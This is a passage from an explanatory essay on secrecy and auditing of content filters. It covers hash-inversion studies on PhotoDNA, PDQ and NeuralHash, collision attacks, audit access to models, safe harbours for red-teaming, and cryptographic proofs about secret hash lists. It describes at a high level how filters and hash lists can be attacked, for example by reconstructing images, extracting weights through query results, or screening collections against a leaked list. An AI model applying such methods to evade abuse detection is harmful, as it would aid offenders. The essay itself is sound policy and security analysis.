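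To test this promise, the researchers used celebrity portraits and no explicit pictures. They trained one network to draw a portrait from a hash and another to tell drawn portraits from real ones, so that each made the other improve. A thousand portraits were enough to produce pictures with recognisable features, such as hair colour and face shape, for all four hash functions they tried.

They then measured the similarity between the drawn and the original portraits by computing perceptual hashes of both and counting how many bits agreed. The averages for the three functions that organisations have used or planned to use against child abuse images were:

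| The network drew from | Length of the hash | Agreement measured with aHash, a simple hash | Agreement measured with PDQ | Agreement measured with NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | 1,152 bits | 87% | 61% | 74% |
| PDQ | 256 bits | 66% | 55% | 60% |
| NeuralHash | 96 bits | 71% | 53% | 73% |

Two unrelated pictures agree on about half their bits by chance, so these percentages are less alarming than they look. Hawkes and colleagues write that 50% agreement means they correctly reconstructed half of a picture's features, but one would get roughly the same result without having seen the hash. Portraits also resemble each other, so portraits of two different celebrities would probably agree on more than half their bits. The paper's table does not include this comparison.

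The result for PDQ is especially weak. The network was given a portrait's PDQ hash, yet the hash of the portrait it produced matched the original hash on only 55% of the bits, so it evidently didn't use most of the information it had. A larger network trained on more pictures might do much better, so this result doesn't prove that PDQ hashes are safe.

Madden and colleagues recovered less from the hashes. They trained networks on handwritten digits, celebrity faces and a varied set of animals and vehicles. Reconstruction failed on the varied set, even after they simplified the pictures to black and white. It partly worked for digits and faces, but only with PhotoDNA, and the faces were not recognisable. They argue that the networks mostly reproduce what all the training pictures have in common.

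In both studies, PhotoDNA's long hashes revealed more than those of PDQ or NeuralHash, but their conclusions differ on whether a reconstructed image could identify a person. Neither study asked people to match a reconstructed face to one of ten real ones, which would test this directly. Both used small pictures of faces, and Hawkes and colleagues left whole bodies for later work.

A leaked hash can be harmful even if nobody can reconstruct anything from it. Someone who already has a picture, such as a blackmailer, can compute its hash and look for it in the leaked list. A match would suggest that the victim had reported the picture.

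Hawkes and colleagues advise people to report a picture only if they are sure it is already online or seriously expect someone to upload it soon. On present evidence this seems too cautious for a teenager who is being threatened, because the threat is real and pictures reconstructed from PDQ hashes are poor. It also isn't the teenager's job to solve the problem. The researchers give better advice to the operators, which is to use private set intersection, the method Apple had planned to use, so that a company would learn only which reported hashes match pictures it already has. However, companies store billions of pictures while each person reports only a few, and the researchers knew of no protocol suited to both this imbalance and NCMEC's role as an intermediary.

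They wrote to NCMEC twice between August and December 2023 but received no answer, and the promise stayed on the website. Because PDQ is open, they could confirm that the service used it and then test what its hashes reveal. The danger of inversion is therefore a good reason to encrypt lists of hashes, but a poor one to hide the function that computes them.

The other three cases are less clear. The brief attempt to reconstruct SafetyCore's training pictures failed, but the weights of a fraud model or a filter trained on private messages might still reveal information about individual customers or users. Makers therefore have a reason to test for this before they publish anything.

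### What offenders could learn from a list

There is another, stronger argument for keeping hash lists secret. Caudill explains that NCMEC protects its list so that criminals can't find out which images companies are looking for and which nobody has catalogued yet. An offender with a readable list and the hash function could check a whole collection and share only the pictures that aren't on the list.

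A bank has good reason to keep its fraud model's thresholds private, because a fraudster could learn from them how large a payment can be before the bank questions it. That reason doesn't apply to a nudity filter, since everyone knows what it is supposed to detect. The details of a language-model filter would also reveal much less than those of a fraud model, since the forbidden subjects are mostly easy to guess.

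But because the hash list is secret, the public can't check that it contains only hashes of illegal images. The companies that use it can't check either. Abelson and colleagues explain that a company gives its hash function to an organisation such as NCMEC or Britain's Internet Watch Foundation and gets back a list of hashes. In many countries it would be a crime for the company to keep the pictures.

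Caudill concludes that everyone has to trust NCMEC not to add other material, such as political content, and points out that companies have already used PhotoDNA for other purposes. In 2016 Facebook and others began using it against terrorist content. Most people would approve of that, but governments disagree about who is a terrorist, and some apply the word to religious minorities or political opponents.

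### Degrees of access

Testers don't always need the weights, and some of what they do need isn't in the weights. Casper and colleagues distinguish access to the model from "outside-the-box" access to its training data, documentation and internal test results. The main ways of giving access differ in what a tester can learn and in what could go wrong:

| Form of access | What a tester can do | Main weakness |
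|---|---|---|
| Queries through an app or interface | Measure the errors of the complete system | Can't examine its parts separately |
| Programs that run on the maker's servers | Compute gradients and read internal values without copying the weights | The results may give the weights away |
| Visits to the maker's offices | Examine the model, its training data and internal reports | Expensive, and the contract may forbid publication |
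| Copies for selected researchers | Repeat and extend tests independently | The maker may choose friendly researchers |
| Published weights | Anyone can test the model | Attackers can too |

Auditors disagree about how much access an audit needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access provides concrete evidence about the system that people actually use, works for any type of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. Casper and colleagues consider it insufficient, partly because it doesn't allow an auditor to study an input or output filter separately from the rest of the system. CyCraft had this difficulty when it tested Apple's language model. The two positions are compatible, since query access can be enough for an informative audit but too little for a rigorous one.

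Three contributors to the paper by Casper and colleagues worked for Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems and so could benefit from a demand for deeper audits. Companies have the opposite interest. While lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

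Running programs on the maker's servers is a compromise that lets testers use the weights without taking them away. In one version, testers develop their tests on a mock model, then send them to the maker, which runs them on the real one. But the results can reveal more than the maker intended. For example, if a test shows the total that one neuron computes before any further step, a tester could work out that neuron's weights by changing one input at a time, as an attacker could with the dog filter's score. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure in which the maker can object to a request and somebody else decides.

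Visiting auditors would suit the fraud model well. They could run the bank's past payments through the model, compare error rates across customer groups and check whether its explanations are true, without taking the model or anyone's data out of the building. Casper and colleagues cite nuclear inspections as a precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. Financial auditors also work with confidential information, under contracts and laws that punish leaks and conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own employees may be the greater risk, since competitors regularly try to hire them.

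Confidentiality can defeat the purpose of an audit. If an auditor finds that a fraud model blocks twice as many honest payments from one group as from another but is allowed to tell only the bank, the bank's customers are no better off. A contract could protect the weights and personal data while guaranteeing the auditor's right to publish error rates. A company can share a function widely under nondisclosure agreements and still leave the public poorly informed about it, as happened with PhotoDNA.

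Having researchers visit to test the nudity filter would be an expensive way to protect a file that is already on people's phones. Giving copies to selected researchers would make more sense, and so would publishing the filter if the training data poses no risk. Meta did both for its scam filter. A maker that gives copies only to researchers it likes will get a less independent test, so it helps if a university or a regulator chooses the researchers.

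### Protection and delay

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people for testing in good faith. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise neither to sue researchers who follow the rules nor to close their accounts. Their later paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), adds that testers should use standard reports for flaws and that companies should pass these on to others whose systems may have the same flaw.

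The last idea is useful for filters, because many products may contain the same classifier or adapt the same public model. But a safe harbour doesn't give testers anything new to examine, so it helps most with the nudity filter, which they already have on their own phones. Testing the fraud model would involve making suspicious payments, so the bank would have to agree on the accounts and amounts beforehand. For illegal images, a company's promise isn't enough, because the company can't exempt anyone from criminal law.

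Delayed disclosure is another compromise. A tester tells the maker first and publishes after a set period, or earlier if the maker has repaired the flaw. Deryck and colleagues coordinated their work on PhotoDNA with Microsoft, according to CyberInsider. The delay is most valuable when a repair is possible. If it isn't, a longer wait mainly keeps the public from learning that the filter is weak, so it makes more sense to publish the attack's success rate after a reasonable time and keep the working attack private for longer.

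Independent researchers can also make progress without anyone's cooperation. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel used black-box methods to find collisions in NeuralHash and PhotoDNA. They note that the designs and detailed specifications of many widely used functions are still proprietary.

### Proofs about a secret list

The hash list of illegal images is the hardest of the four cases, because there are strong reasons both to keep it secret and to check it. Cryptography can partly resolve this conflict. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) presents protocols for systems like the one Apple planned, which prove certain facts about a list without publishing it.

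The first protocol proves that particular outside groups have approved the list. Apple's plan relied on auditors for this, whereas a public proof would let anyone verify that the approved list is the one in use. The proof couldn't show that the groups had approved the list freely or examined it carefully.

The second proves that a particular lawful picture is not on the list. For example, suppose a list contains the numbers 12, 40, 63 and 90 in order, and its keeper has published a fingerprint that fixes the whole list. The keeper could prove that 57 is missing by showing that 40 and 63 are next to each other. This proof reveals two entries, so a protocol for illegal images has to prove that a picture is absent without revealing the entries on either side.

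A newspaper could use such a proof to confirm that its photo of a protest isn't on the system's list. But people have to know which picture to ask about, and a government that wanted to track a leaked document would be unlikely to tell anyone which version it had added. The keeper of the list also can't answer every request, because offenders could then learn which of their pictures haven't been catalogued, and the list's secrecy is supposed to prevent that. Someone therefore has to decide whether a picture is lawful before the keeper answers.

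The third protocol ensures that users eventually learn about false matches. This would help people contest mistakes and give outsiders a way to count them.

Scheffler and colleagues describe the protocols as practical and compatible with existing designs for private matching. They also say that technology alone can't fully settle whether people should trust the list or the software that uses it. The proofs leave users with less to take on trust, but users still depend on the judgement of the people who classify the pictures.
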